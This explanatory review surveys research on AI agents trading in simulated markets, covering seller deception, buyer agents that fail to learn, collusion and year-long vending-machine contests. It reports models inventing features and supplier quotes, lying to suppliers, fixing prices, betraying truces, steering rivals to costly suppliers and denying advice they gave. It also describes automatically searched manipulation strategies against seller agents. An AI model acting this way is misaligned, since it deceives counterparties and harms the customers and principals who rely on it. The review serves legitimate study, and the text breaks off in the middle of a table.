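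The buyers could not see ratings, switch to a second tool or remember earlier failures. Once all ten descriptions promised nearly the same things, even a perfectly rational buyer could have done little better than guess. The buyers' losses therefore do not mean that they were gullible, and a more capable buyer model would not have solved the problem.

In the other markets, the sellers' restraint protected buyers, but whoever writes a seller's instructions can weaken that restraint. In shorter reruns, adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tools returned was enough to restrain Gemini 3.8 Flash. Adding a sentence that said revenue depended entirely on being selected made it exaggerate more.

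*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) simulates merchants that see their rivals' listings and then write their own in each round. It scores fabrication as the share of added features that the product does not have, so a merchant that adds five features, two of them false, scores 40%. According to Tang and colleagues, merchants whose task was to beat a rival invented features even when they were instructed to be honest.

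### Searching for arguments that work

A dishonest party can also search for persuasive arguments automatically. Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, but for a dishonest buyer facing an ordinary seller. The goods were coffee beans worth $4 each to the seller and $8 each to the buyer, and the two had five turns to agree on a price. The researchers counted a loss whenever the seller accepted less than $4.

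A language model generated about 30,000 strategies for the buyer from 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many of which had nothing to do with trade. The strategies included made-up treaties, imaginary technical limits on payment and invented emergencies, most of which a human seller would dismiss at once. GPT-5 never sold at a loss in 1,000 games without these strategies, but it did in 0.5% of games with them. The rate with them was 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% for Qwen3-4B. Huang and colleagues suggest that models have learned to resist familiar pressure tactics but not arguments that hardly anyone would try on a person.

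These averages may greatly understate what a tuned opponent could achieve. Suppose one strategy in 100 makes GPT-5 sell at a loss half the time and the other 99 never work. The average loss rate would be 0.5%, but a buyer who found the successful strategy would use it in every deal. Huang and colleagues report a loss rate for each model but not for the most successful strategies. They also generated the whole pool beforehand, so no strategy improved on one that had nearly worked. And their measure excludes bad deals that don't result in a loss, such as selling a bean for $4.10.

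### Newer models and revised text

More capable models seem better at ignoring crude manipulation, including prompt injection. But newer models are not always more resistant, since GPT-OSS-20b came out after GPT-4.1 and was far easier to fool. Magentic's published results stop at the models of 2025, and the evidence for later models is only indirect. For example, Huang and colleagues state that forthcoming tests found a similar pattern of vulnerability in GPT-5.4.

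Believing a dishonest seller does not always cost the buyer money. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, a judging model rated the better-informed sellers as misleading and the buyers as mildly credulous. Yet buyers running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 took 69% and 59% of the surplus from those sellers. The sellers could mislead buyers only about the lowest price they would accept, and each buyer knew what the item was worth to it. False claims do more damage when they concern what the buyer will receive, as in the tool market. The same study found that training agents to earn more made them stronger bargainers and less honest, so sellers that optimize for profit may become more deceptive without anyone intending it.

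How well an agent resists fixed text seems to be a poor guide to how well it resists text revised in response to its choices. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the blatant lies in Magentic's test. In the mock-store experiment, however, a single honest rewrite of a product's description, based on the buyer's past choices, raised the product's share by as much as 21.8 percentage points with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 with Gemini. The comparison is imperfect because Magentic's customers had exact requirements, while the mock store's agents only had to find a good product for a typical person, which left the description more room to influence them. Choosing a better-described product is also not necessarily a mistake.

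The tool market allows a cleaner comparison because the buyers, tools and questions stayed the same while the vendors' descriptions changed. A test that used only the original descriptions would have recorded a success rate of almost 90% on Amazon and missed the possible fall to 30%. However, the original descriptions were mostly accurate, so this result does not show how well buyers that had resisted fixed lies would resist better ones.

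A researcher could tune a seller of inferior goods against a buyer's agent that passes Magentic's test, and measure how the buyer's losses grow as the seller revises its text. Tang and colleagues review several studies in which attackers tune a tool's description until agents prefer it, but the tools in those studies are usually identical or simulated. Such studies can show that an agent is easy to steer without measuring how much its user loses.

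Marketplaces could also give agents evidence that doesn't come from the seller. Tang and colleagues propose that a platform that runs the tools publish each tool's actual output next to its description. They did not test this, and it would be harder for goods whose quality the platform never observes. For those, a marketplace would have to rely on buyers' reports, which sellers can also manipulate. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), sellers' agents exploited weaknesses in a reputation system without being instructed to.

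## Repeated markets and learning from being cheated

Trading agents are accused of going back to sellers who cheated them, a more serious failing than falling for a false listing once, which anyone can do. To test this, researchers need a market that runs for several rounds and in which buyers learn how each purchase turned out. In the few markets of this kind, some buyers' agents did keep losing money, although not always because they had failed to learn.

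### How an agent can learn while its model stays the same

The model does not change between deals, so anything an agent has learned must be in the text the model reads before its next decision. That text can include the transcript of earlier rounds, notes the agent saved, and ratings from other buyers.

As a transcript grows, the software around the model may show it only the latest part. In the repeated games of *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), the model sees the ten most recent rounds. A partner who cheated every eleventh round would always face a model with no record of the last time. Saved notes help only if the agent wrote down who cheated it. Ratings can arrive too late, and a seller can escape bad ones by changing its name. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a market in which deceptive sellers trade under many identities.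 A longer record can also have drawbacks. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that remembering more past rounds made agents less inclined to cooperate.

An agent may keep losing to the same partner because it hasn't noticed the loss or doesn't understand its cause, in which case better information would help. It may instead have noticed the loss and carried on as before, in which case a better decision procedure would help. If it had no better partner, staying was reasonable, and the market itself needs to be improved.

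### A market with hidden quality

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* describes TruthMarketTwin, a simulated online market in which OpenAI's GPT-4o plays every buyer and seller. Each run has ten sellers, ten buyers and ten rounds, and the researchers ran each condition five times.

Each seller starts a round with $18 to spend on production. It chooses the real quality of its goods and, separately, the quality it advertises. A high-quality unit costs $4 to make and is worth $12 to a buyer, while a low-quality unit costs $2 and is worth $4. The market fixes the price at $8 for goods advertised as high quality and $3 for those advertised as low quality, so sellers cannot compete on price.

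Each buyer has $60 per round and sees the advertised quality, the price and the seller's counts of positive and negative ratings. Immediately after buying, it learns the real quality and therefore whether it was cheated. It then rates the sale, but other buyers see the rating only after a delay. The agents keep a memory of their own results.

In one version of the market, ratings are the only protection. In the other, a seller can also attach a guarantee by staking $8 on a claim of high quality. If the claim is false, the buyer can pay a $1 fee and collect the stake. The payoffs are:

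seller's profit = price for advertised quality − cost of real quality − any stake lost

buyer's utility = value of real quality − price for advertised quality + any stake collected, less the fee

| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly advertised | 8 − 4 = $4 | 12 − 8 = $4 |
| Low quality, advertised as high | 8 − 2 = $6 | 4 − 8 = −$4 |
| The same, after a successful guarantee claim | 8 − 2 − 8 = −$2 | 4 − 8 + 8 − 1 = $3 |

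Without a guarantee, cheating earns the seller $2 more than an honest high-quality sale. With a guarantee, cheating earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, where p is the chance that the buyer makes a claim, so an honest sale earns more if p is above 1/4.

The table below gives the average results per run. Buyers' total utility is the market's consumer welfare.

| | Ratings alone | Ratings and guarantees |
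|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Deceptive sales | 45.8 (12.8%) | 14.0 (3.0%) |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total utility | $776 | $1,485 |

Guarantees almost doubled consumer welfare, mostly by increasing genuine high-quality sales, which rose from 216.0 to 364.6 per run and added $594. The direct saving to buyers from fewer deceptive sales was smaller, at $127.

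### What buyers did after a deceptive sale

The market as a whole did not punish cheating. Buyers bought every unit listed, in every condition, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. Buyers had enough money to buy from honest and dishonest sellers alike. In the market with ratings alone, they spent about $238 of their combined $600 in an average round. They could also have refused to buy suspicious goods, but they never did.

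Individual buyers may still have learned to avoid sellers who had cheated them. Buyers shopped one after another in random order, so someone else could have bought the goods that a cheated buyer passed up. The published totals do not show how often a buyer returned to a seller who had cheated it.

Buying was also sensible on average. With ratings alone, 17.5% of the goods advertised as high quality were fakes, so buyers gained an average of $2.60 per purchase of these goods (0.825 × 4 − 0.175 × 4). A buyer should refuse the goods a seller advertises as high quality only if it expects more than half of them to be fake. Purchases from sellers above that threshold would be much better evidence of a failure to learn.

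Some buyers evidently noticed the fraud. In the market with ratings alone, much of the sellers' written reasoning was about recovering from negative ratings.

The sellers made far less money than they could have. For $18, a seller can make nine low-quality units and sell them as high quality for a profit of $54, or make four high-quality units for a profit of $16. Since no seller lost a sale because of ratings, cheating every time was the most profitable policy, but the sellers earned only about $12 each per round. If all ten had cheated every time and the buyers had kept buying until their money ran out, the buyers would have lost $2,800 per run instead of gaining $776. A developer who used $776 as a forecast would be assuming that sellers will keep missing this obvious strategy.

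The guarantees look less secure for the same reason. They were optional, and goods sold just as completely without them, so a calculating seller would have offered none and gone on cheating. The reported totals are also exactly what the sales figures would give if no buyer collected a stake. Either the remaining 14 deceptive sales carried no guarantee, or the buyers did not claim, or the totals omit the payouts. The guarantees therefore seem to have changed how GPT-4o sellers behaved without costing cheats much money. A seller trained to maximise profit might not respond the same way.

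The rate of deception also varied widely between set-ups. The researchers' separate study of seller intentions, also in a market with ratings alone, recorded 131.6 deceptive listings per run, or 26.2% of the total. In other runs, they posted alarming news in the sellers' chat about higher platform fees, a price war or a loan payment due within days. They expected this pressure to encourage fraud, but deceptive sales averaged only 7.4 to 9.8 per run with ratings alone. Guarantees reduced the average to zero under the fee increase and 1.0 under the loan, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 in the price war. The 12.8% figure therefore comes from one configuration of one 2024 model and is a poor guide to how often sellers' agents cheat in general.

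### Experts whose work the customer cannot judge

Buyers in TruthMarketTwin learn what they bought, but a driver whose car runs again after an expensive repair may never know whether a cheaper one would have fixed it. Economists call such services credence goods. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play four experts and four customers in this kind of market for 16 rounds, and ran 15 markets per condition.

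In each round, a customer has a minor or a serious problem with equal probability, and only the experts know which. A cheap treatment costs the expert $2 and solves minor problems. An expensive one costs $6 and solves both kinds. A solved problem is worth $10 to the customer, and a customer who visits no expert receives $1.60. Experts post a price for each treatment, but they can give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

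If an expert always does that, the customer pays the higher price every time but gets $10 only half the time. At a price of $5, the customer's average gain is $5 − $5 = $0. The customer should stay out of the market unless the price is $3 or less.

Erlei and Meub instructed the experts in one condition to maximise their own payoffs, and let customers recognise each expert from round to round. Almost no customers bought at the opening prices. The experts then cut their prices, and from the fourth round nearly all the customers were buying. But the higher price settled between $4 and $6, and the experts planned to undertreat nearly every serious problem throughout. The four customers earned a total of $55 over the 16 rounds, compared with the $102 they would have earned by never buying.

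These customers had enough information to detect cheating. Diagnoses were always correct and the expensive treatment always worked, so a single unsolved problem proved that the expert had undertreated the customer. Each customer's prompt included its own history of prices, choices and payoffs. Switching experts would hardly have helped, because they all cheated, but staying at home would have been better in every round.

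Erlei and Meub conclude that the customers looked at prices and ignored the experts' incentives. Their clearest evidence comes from one-round markets in which an expert had to charge for the treatment it actually gave. In one condition, the cheap treatment was priced at $4 on average and the expensive one at $7. The expert made $2 on the cheap treatment and $1 on the expensive one, so it had a reason to undertreat. Every customer bought, for an expected gain of $1. In another condition, the prices were $5 and $9, and the expert made $3 either way, so it had no reason to cheat. No customer bought, although buying from an honest expert would have gained them $3 on average.

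Customers did not always lose. When Erlei and Meub gave the experts no objective, customers who could recognise them earned $184, well above the value of staying out of the market, and those who could not earned $103. The pattern reversed with self-interested experts, where customers who could recognise them earned $55 and those who could not earned $160. Luck may have contributed to these differences, because some of the higher totals exceed what the reported prices and rates of fraud would imply.

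Erlei and Meub compare their results with a 2011 laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter that used almost the same rules. Human customers who could recognise the experts earned an average of $0.94 per round, while GPT-5.1 customers with self-interested experts earned $0.87. Both groups would have earned more by staying out of the market, which paid $1.60. An agent that keeps buying from dishonest experts may therefore be repeating a human mistake, although the experts in the human experiment were more honest, undertreating 64% of serious problems.

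### Sellers who agree on prices

Buyers can also lose repeatedly when sellers stop competing, even if the goods are exactly as described. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes eight-round auctions between three buyers and three sellers, all of them language models from 2025. The agents could message each other. Their instructions were to maximise profit over the whole session and did not mention coordination. In many games the sellers agreed on a minimum price or took turns making the best sale.

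The report on these auctions does not give a total cost to buyers. In one game, a seller told the other sellers that they had pushed the trading price from 66 to 83. If that was accurate, buyers paid 17 more per trade. A language model rated the transcripts for illegality, giving at least 7 out of 10 to 75% of Grok 4's games and 19% of Grok 3 Beta's, the lowest rate. These scores probably overstate the harm to buyers, because in some of the worst-rated games one buyer and one seller agreed on a price between themselves, which resembles ordinary haggling.

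*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compares a market with and without a chat channel for sellers. The market had five buyers and five sellers, mostly running on GPT-4.1, and lasted 30 rounds. Each lot of metal was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so a price of $90 would split the surplus evenly.

| Condition | Average price | Buyer's surplus per lot |
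|---|---|---|
| No chat | $87.71 | $12.29 |
| Chat | $90.52 | $9.48 |
| Chat, with a warning that a regulator is watching | $86.24 | $13.76 |
| Chat, with a threat from the chief executive over low margins | $96.26 | $3.74 |
| Chat, with both messages | $96.16 | $3.84 |

Adding chat alone raised the price buyers paid by $2.81 per lot, but the uncertainty ranges of the two prices overlap. Buyers may have lost more from trades that never happened. Sellers earned more on each sale with chat, but their total profit was lower ($451 against $613). Dividing profit by the average margin suggests about 43 trades with chat and 79 without. At those volumes, buyers' total surplus would have fallen from roughly $980 to $410. These estimates are rough because profits varied widely between sessions.

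The chief executive's threat had a much clearer effect, cutting the buyer's surplus per lot by 61% compared with chat alone. The warning about the regulator did almost nothing to offset this. A buyer in this position gains little from recognising the agreement, because if all five sellers hold out for $96, its only options are to pay that price or not buy.

### Repeated games

Markets are complicated enough that a buyer could miss signs of cheating. Repeated matrix games remove that difficulty. In each round, two players each choose between two options, a small table determines the payoffs, and the prompt lists every earlier choice.

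The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent that cannot learn from being cheated would keep cooperating with a partner who defects.

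In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) paired GPT-4 with a partner that defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the ten rounds. After the defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again unless the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

Affonso tested 25 later models and measured how often each one cooperated, depending on what its partner had done in the previous round.

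| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The first three models responded sharply to being cheated. *SODE* (2026) scores this response as the fall in an agent's cooperation rate after a partner exploits it, and treats a low score as a sign of vulnerability. The starting rate also matters, since GPT-5 Nano scores low only because it hardly ever cooperates in the first place. Llama 3.3 70B is the only model in the table that a partner could get to cooperate more by defecting.

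A model that reliably punishes defection can still be exploited in the last round. The prompts announced the number of rounds, yet Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth and final round, while Gemini 3 Pro never did. A partner who knew this could cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, leaving Claude no later round in which to respond. The loss is small in a ten-round game, but a seller about to close its account could plan such a defection. Affonso's evidence on the newest models is thin, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

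*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) studies a setting closer to trade. Agents running on models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol act as customers and suppliers who write contracts and then decide whether to honour them. When the other side broke its contract, the agents retaliated in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games. In at most 22.2%, they kept complying while the other side exploited them. As suppliers, the agents also broke contracts with a cooperative customer in up to 42% of games.

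Current models can therefore respond to cheating when the record clearly shows it and they have an obvious way to retaliate. The customers in Erlei and Meub's market had to infer the cheating from an unsolved problem, and their only effective response was to stop buying altogether.

### Noticing without acting

Akata and colleagues also found a game in which GPT-4 recognised a pattern but failed to use it. Two players score only if they choose the same option, but each scores more with a different one. GPT-4's partner alternated between the two options, as people often do to be fair. GPT-4 kept choosing the option that gave it more points, and so missed half of the available points.

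The researchers then asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next move. Its predictions were correct from the fifth round onwards, so it had detected the alternation. It acted on this pattern only when they asked it to predict before choosing, and it then began to alternate from the sixth round. Cosentino and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in their bargaining agents, which correctly described what the other side wanted but failed to use that information when bargaining.

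*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (November 2026) measures the same two steps without questioning the model. After each sentence of a model's reasoning, the researchers estimate how strongly it believes that it faces a particular type of opponent and how likely it is to defect. In one game against an opponent that always cooperates, the likelihood of defection rose sharply once the model had correctly identified the opponent's type. Here the model did act on what it had noticed, by exploiting a generous partner. The same method could show whether a buyer's agent has identified a dishonest seller before it buys again.

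### Learning from payoffs

An agent might also learn to avoid a bad partner without understanding what the partner is doing, because it earns more from others. Researchers measure this kind of learning by regret, the gap between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by sticking to the single best choice throughout. If the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, the agent is learning.

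*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found that models of the time often did nearly as well over many rounds as if they had always chosen the single best option, when the researchers told them after each round what every option would have earned them. Buyers rarely get that information. They see only what they received from the seller they chose, and must try other sellers to find out whether they are better.

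In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested this harder problem and added misleading names. In one version, an agent repeatedly chooses among three fields with average yields of 75, 50 and 25. The worst field is called "Productive Grassland" and the best is called "Arid Desert". Regret ranges from 0, for always choosing the best field, to 1, for always choosing the worst.

OLMo-3.1 32B had a regret of 0.97, so it almost never left the worst field. Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.28. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's was 0.15, the same as that of a standard algorithm that cannot read the names. But Gemini's regret rose to 0.56 when it was recommending clothes and the item names were misleading. When the names were random strings of letters and digits, its regret was 0.15 in every version.

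A seller with an attractive description and poor goods could keep an agent as a customer in the same way. The agent's record shows that it is getting 25, but not that 75 is available elsewhere. All three models are fairly small, so the results may not apply to the strongest ones.

Austin and colleagues also found that models explored much more when the payoffs were negative, even though the differences between the options were the same. If this holds in trade, a seller who leaves the buyer a small gain is less likely to lose that buyer than one who causes a loss. The adaptive seller in the 20-round pricing example left the buyer a small gain for six rounds while gradually raising its price.

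Experience does not always help models, even when feedback is plentiful. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), human groups improved over successive games, while groups of models usually stayed at the same level over ten games and sometimes got worse.

### Telling the explanations apart

The studies differ in how well they distinguish agents that did not notice they were being cheated from agents that noticed but did not change their behavior or had no better option.

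| Study | Could the agent see its loss? | Was there a better option? | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* | Yes, after each purchase | Depends on the seller | Whether cheated buyers returned to the same seller |
| Erlei and Meub | Yes, in its payoffs | Yes, staying at home | Whether customers realised that experts were cheating |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Yes, in the price | Probably not, if all sellers held out | Whether buyers recognised the agreement |
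| Austin and colleagues | Only by trying other options | Yes | Whether stronger models would explore more |
| Akata and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Whether current models behave the same way |

Only Akata and colleagues clearly show an agent that noticed and did not change its behavior, and their model is from 2023. Erlei and Meub rule out the lack of a better option as an explanation, but they cannot tell whether their customers failed to work out that an unsolved problem meant fraud or worked it out and bought anyway because the price looked low.

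A market experiment could separate all three. The researcher would include one honest seller who charges the same price as the cheats, so the buyer always has a better option. Before each purchase, the buyer's agent would estimate how likely each seller is to cheat. An agent that rates a cheating seller as honest has not noticed the cheating, while one that rates the seller as dishonest and still buys from it has noticed but not changed its behavior. Half of the runs should omit the question, because asking it may improve the agent's choices, as it did for GPT-4.

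### Whether sellers adapted faster than buyers

In TruthMarketTwin, sellers changed their behaviour more visibly than buyers, but not in a way that hurt buyers more. With ratings alone, sellers made 48.2 low-quality units in the first round and only 10 to 13 per round from the second, while buyers kept buying everything. Sellers also wiped out their ratings by re-entering the market under a new identity 10.6 times per run, which did not help them because bad ratings had not lost them any sales. They seem to have acted on a general idea of how reputations work instead of on what was happening in their own market.

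In the market for expert services, both sides adjusted within about four rounds. Customers pushed prices down by refusing to buy until they fell. With self-interested experts whom customers could recognise, the average price paid was $4.11, compared with $5.80 in the human experiment. The experts tried to cheat from the first round rather than learning to do so, and fraud hardly changed because customers never made it unprofitable.

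The market for software tools in *Toolflation* comes closest to showing that sellers gain an advantage over buyers. Sellers could see sales figures as they rewrote their descriptions over 19 rounds, and in the worst case the buyers' success rate fell by two-thirds. But the buyers could not remember earlier failures, so they could not learn from them.

No study here gives both sides the same model, memory and feedback and then compares how quickly they learn. That comparison would need at least three versions of one market: one where only buyers keep a record of earlier rounds, one where only sellers do, and one where both do. It would also need more rounds than the 8 to 30 in these markets. Year-long competitions between simulated shops are long enough for rivals to agree a truce, break it and negotiate another.

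## Year-long simulated business competitions

A language model that runs a vending machine for a simulated year has time to make a deal with a rival, break it and make another. Andon Labs, which tests how well AI agents run businesses, has two versions of this simulation. In Vending-Bench 2, a model deals only with suppliers and customers. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models sell to the same customers and can email each other. In 2026, two models that held the Vending-Bench 2 record each lost in the Arena to a rival that cheated less.

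### One machine and its suppliers

In Vending-Bench 2, the agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It goes bankrupt after missing ten days' fees, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the vending machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The score is the agent's cash at the end of the year, averaged over five runs according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

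Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices, and others offer good terms and then switch to worse ones. Deliveries may arrive late, and a supplier may go out of business. The agent cannot reverse a payment, so it has to decide whom to trust before paying. The suppliers haggle, but nobody has tuned them to exploit a particular model.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 paid too much for inventory and also paid in advance for orders from suppliers that then went bankrupt. One of these prepaid orders was about $439, nearly 90% of the cash an agent starts with. Only the overpaying counts as exploitation, because a supplier that goes bankrupt has not profited from its customer's mistake.

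Agents can also exploit suppliers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 won a 40% discount by falsely telling a supplier that it would buy from no one else, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $8,018, above the previous record of $5,478, set by Google's Gemini 3.

Remembering who cheated is difficult over a whole year because an agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per run, but its context window holds only 69,000. At any moment, it can see at most about a thousandth of what it has written. The software trims older text automatically, and the agent has notes and reminders to compensate.

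### A model without training against cheats

Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, did much worse at this business than the model it replaced. Anthropic's test report on Opus 4.8, the *System Card* (2026), gives final balances at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Much of the money went to scam suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent them about 30 times as much cash as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". If that was one of five runs at maximum effort, this payment alone lowered the average balance by about $1,800. Opus 4.8 was also worse at haggling with suppliers, accepting about twice the price that Opus 4.7 negotiated.

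Anthropic attributes the decline to a change in training. It had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, but found that this training also contributed to dishonesty and other misconduct, so it left the training out for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 did not repeat Opus 4.7's misconduct in Vending-Bench, but it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals. Anthropic was working on training that would restore the business skills without the dishonesty.

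This is rare evidence from a developer that resistance to exploitation depends on specific training, and that a newer, generally more capable model can be easier to exploit. But Anthropic did not compare two otherwise identical models, and the missing training cannot easily explain why Opus 4.8's earnings fell by nearly half when it reasoned more. It finished 27% below Opus 4.7 at high effort and 73% below at maximum effort.

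Andon Labs suspects that memory caused the extra loss. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at high effort, so its context window filled up sooner and it had to compact its history into a summary more than twice as often. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and ended up with a dozen overlapping notes. Such an agent might pay a fraudulent supplier twice because it has lost the record of the first payment, but the total sent to scammers does not show how often that happened. The extra reasoning may also have cost money, since the agent's instructions set a price of $100 per million tokens it writes.

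### Competing for the same customers

Vending-Bench Arena puts the competing vending machines at one location, where customers almost always choose the cheapest option. The agents can message each other, trade goods and report a rival for unfair behaviour. In the July 2026 contest, however, every message to management received the same automatic reply and no one intervened, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

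Competition can make an agent's existing weakness more expensive even if no rival targets it. Suppose a poor negotiator pays $3 for a drink that a better one gets for $1.50. Without competitors, the poor negotiator might charge $3.50 and earn 50 cents per bottle. In the Arena, the better negotiator could charge $2.99, less than the poor negotiator paid, and take almost every sale, even though suppliers treated the poor negotiator no worse than before.

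Opus 4.8 had a related problem in the Arena, where it lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. It priced Coke well above its competitors' prices and didn't cut the price even when sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning". Its expensive stock may have discouraged it from lowering the price, but keeping a price at which nothing sold was a mistake regardless of what the stock cost.

### Cartels, bad advice and false quotes

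In the first prominent Arena report of 2026, Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to fix prices, and bottled water rose to $3, according to Futurism. It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and sold KitKats and Snickers to desperate rivals at a considerable markup.

The price agreement hurt the simulated customers, who could not buy cheaper water at the same location. Selling chocolate at a high price to a rival that had run out was hard bargaining, since the rival knew the price and could refuse. The supplier advice was worse, because a rival that followed it would pay more for every order until it looked for another supplier. Several simulated months later, Opus 4.6 denied ever giving such advice.

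The instructions encouraged this behaviour by telling the model to do whatever it took to maximise its final balance, but they did not require deception. Andon Labs later had GPT-5.5 compete against Opus 4.7 under such instructions. Opus 4.7 invented quotes from other suppliers to get lower prices, while the prices GPT-5.5 cited were real. Opus 4.7 also paid none of the hundreds of refund requests it received for faulty items. GPT-5.5 received hundreds too, paid them all, and still made more money.

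GPT-5.5 joined price cartels, but it was tough enough to win without lying to suppliers. Its win weakens any argument that agents must learn to deceive to survive among deceivers. Anthropic's training seems to have made Opus 4.7 both tough and dishonest.

Opus 4.8 also took part in price cartels, though less often than earlier Claude models. In one case it considered whether it might get into trouble for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed it, and raised its core drink prices by about 34%. For a drink that cost $1.50 and had sold for $2, that increase would raise the profit per bottle from 50 cents to $1.18. Opus 4.8 often threatened rivals with a price war if they charged less than the agreed price.

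### Fable 5 starts the cartels and finishes last

In June 2026, Andon Labs ran Claude Fable 5 against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five times. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), only Fable 5 proposed a price cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 finished first, Opus 4.8 second and Fable 5 last.

Refusing to join a price agreement may have helped GPT-5.5. If two rivals agree to charge at least $2.15, a seller outside the agreement can charge $2.14 and take most of their customers without breaking a promise. A cartel can hurt its members when a capable competitor stays out. The five runs do not establish that GPT-5.5 won this way, because it may simply have bought and stocked better.

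Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies and then dictate its prices. Suppose, for example, that Fable 5 buys drinks at $1.50 and supplies them to a rival at $1.80, on condition that the rival charges at least $2.30. Fable 5 can then sell the same drinks at $2.29, earning 79 cents on each one sold from its own machine and 30 cents on each one supplied to the rival. The rival is better off refusing if it can find its own supplier.

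Andon Labs then ran 24 more trials in its other business simulations, 12 with each Claude model. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine and Opus 4.8 in four. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. Some of the difference comes from Fable 5 sending about six times as many emails to other agents, but its emails were also more than twice as likely to be about coordination.

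### The one-cent betrayal

In the July 2026 contest, Claude Opus 5 faced OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that they all charge at least $2.15, promising that everyone would sell out at a profit within a couple of days. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

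Suppose customers at the location buy 30 bottles a day. If all three machines charge $2.15, each sells ten bottles for a profit of 10 × $0.65 = $6.50. If Sol charges $2.14 and takes every sale, its profit nearly triples to 30 × $0.64 = $19.20, and the others earn nothing.

The harm to the other two depends on Sol's stock and how quickly they react. If Sol has only 30 bottles left, it sells out after a day, and the other machines can then sell theirs at $2.15, so their sales are mostly just delayed. If Sol keeps restocking, they lose every sale until they match its price. Once they do, the agreement is worthless, and further one-cent cuts can wipe out everyone's profit. Two days without profit would cancel out Sol's extra $12.70 from the first day.

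Andon Labs counted 11 truces broken by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reports that in one case Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, while both of Kimi K3's competitors undercut its prices. Opus 5 also started wholesaling without being instructed to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail pricing. Like Opus 4.7, it invented competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers.

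Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Some news reports, including Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), instead say Opus 5 won the contest with $11,182. That figure is Opus 5's average over five solo runs in Vending-Bench 2, where it set a record.

The $400 gap between Sol and Opus 5 is too small to show which is the better competitor. It adds up to $2,400 over the contest's six runs, so one large mistake could have decided the order. Opus 4.8's $9,000 membership, for example, was nearly four times that total.

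Even if its rivals' betrayals had wiped out several weeks of Kimi K3's earnings, they would explain only a small part of its $4,000 shortfall. If each model started with $500, Sol gained about $6,900 over the year, or $19 a day. At that rate, losing a full week of earnings would have left Kimi K3 only about $130 worse off. Weaker buying, poor pricing or a year of aggressive competition could account for the rest of the gap.

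### Rankings with and without rivals

Vending-Bench 2 and the Arena use nearly the same task, so comparing a model's rank in the two should give some indication of how it copes with rivals that respond to it. This comparison is possible for three pairs of models.

| Models | Ahead when working alone | Ahead in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 |
| Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
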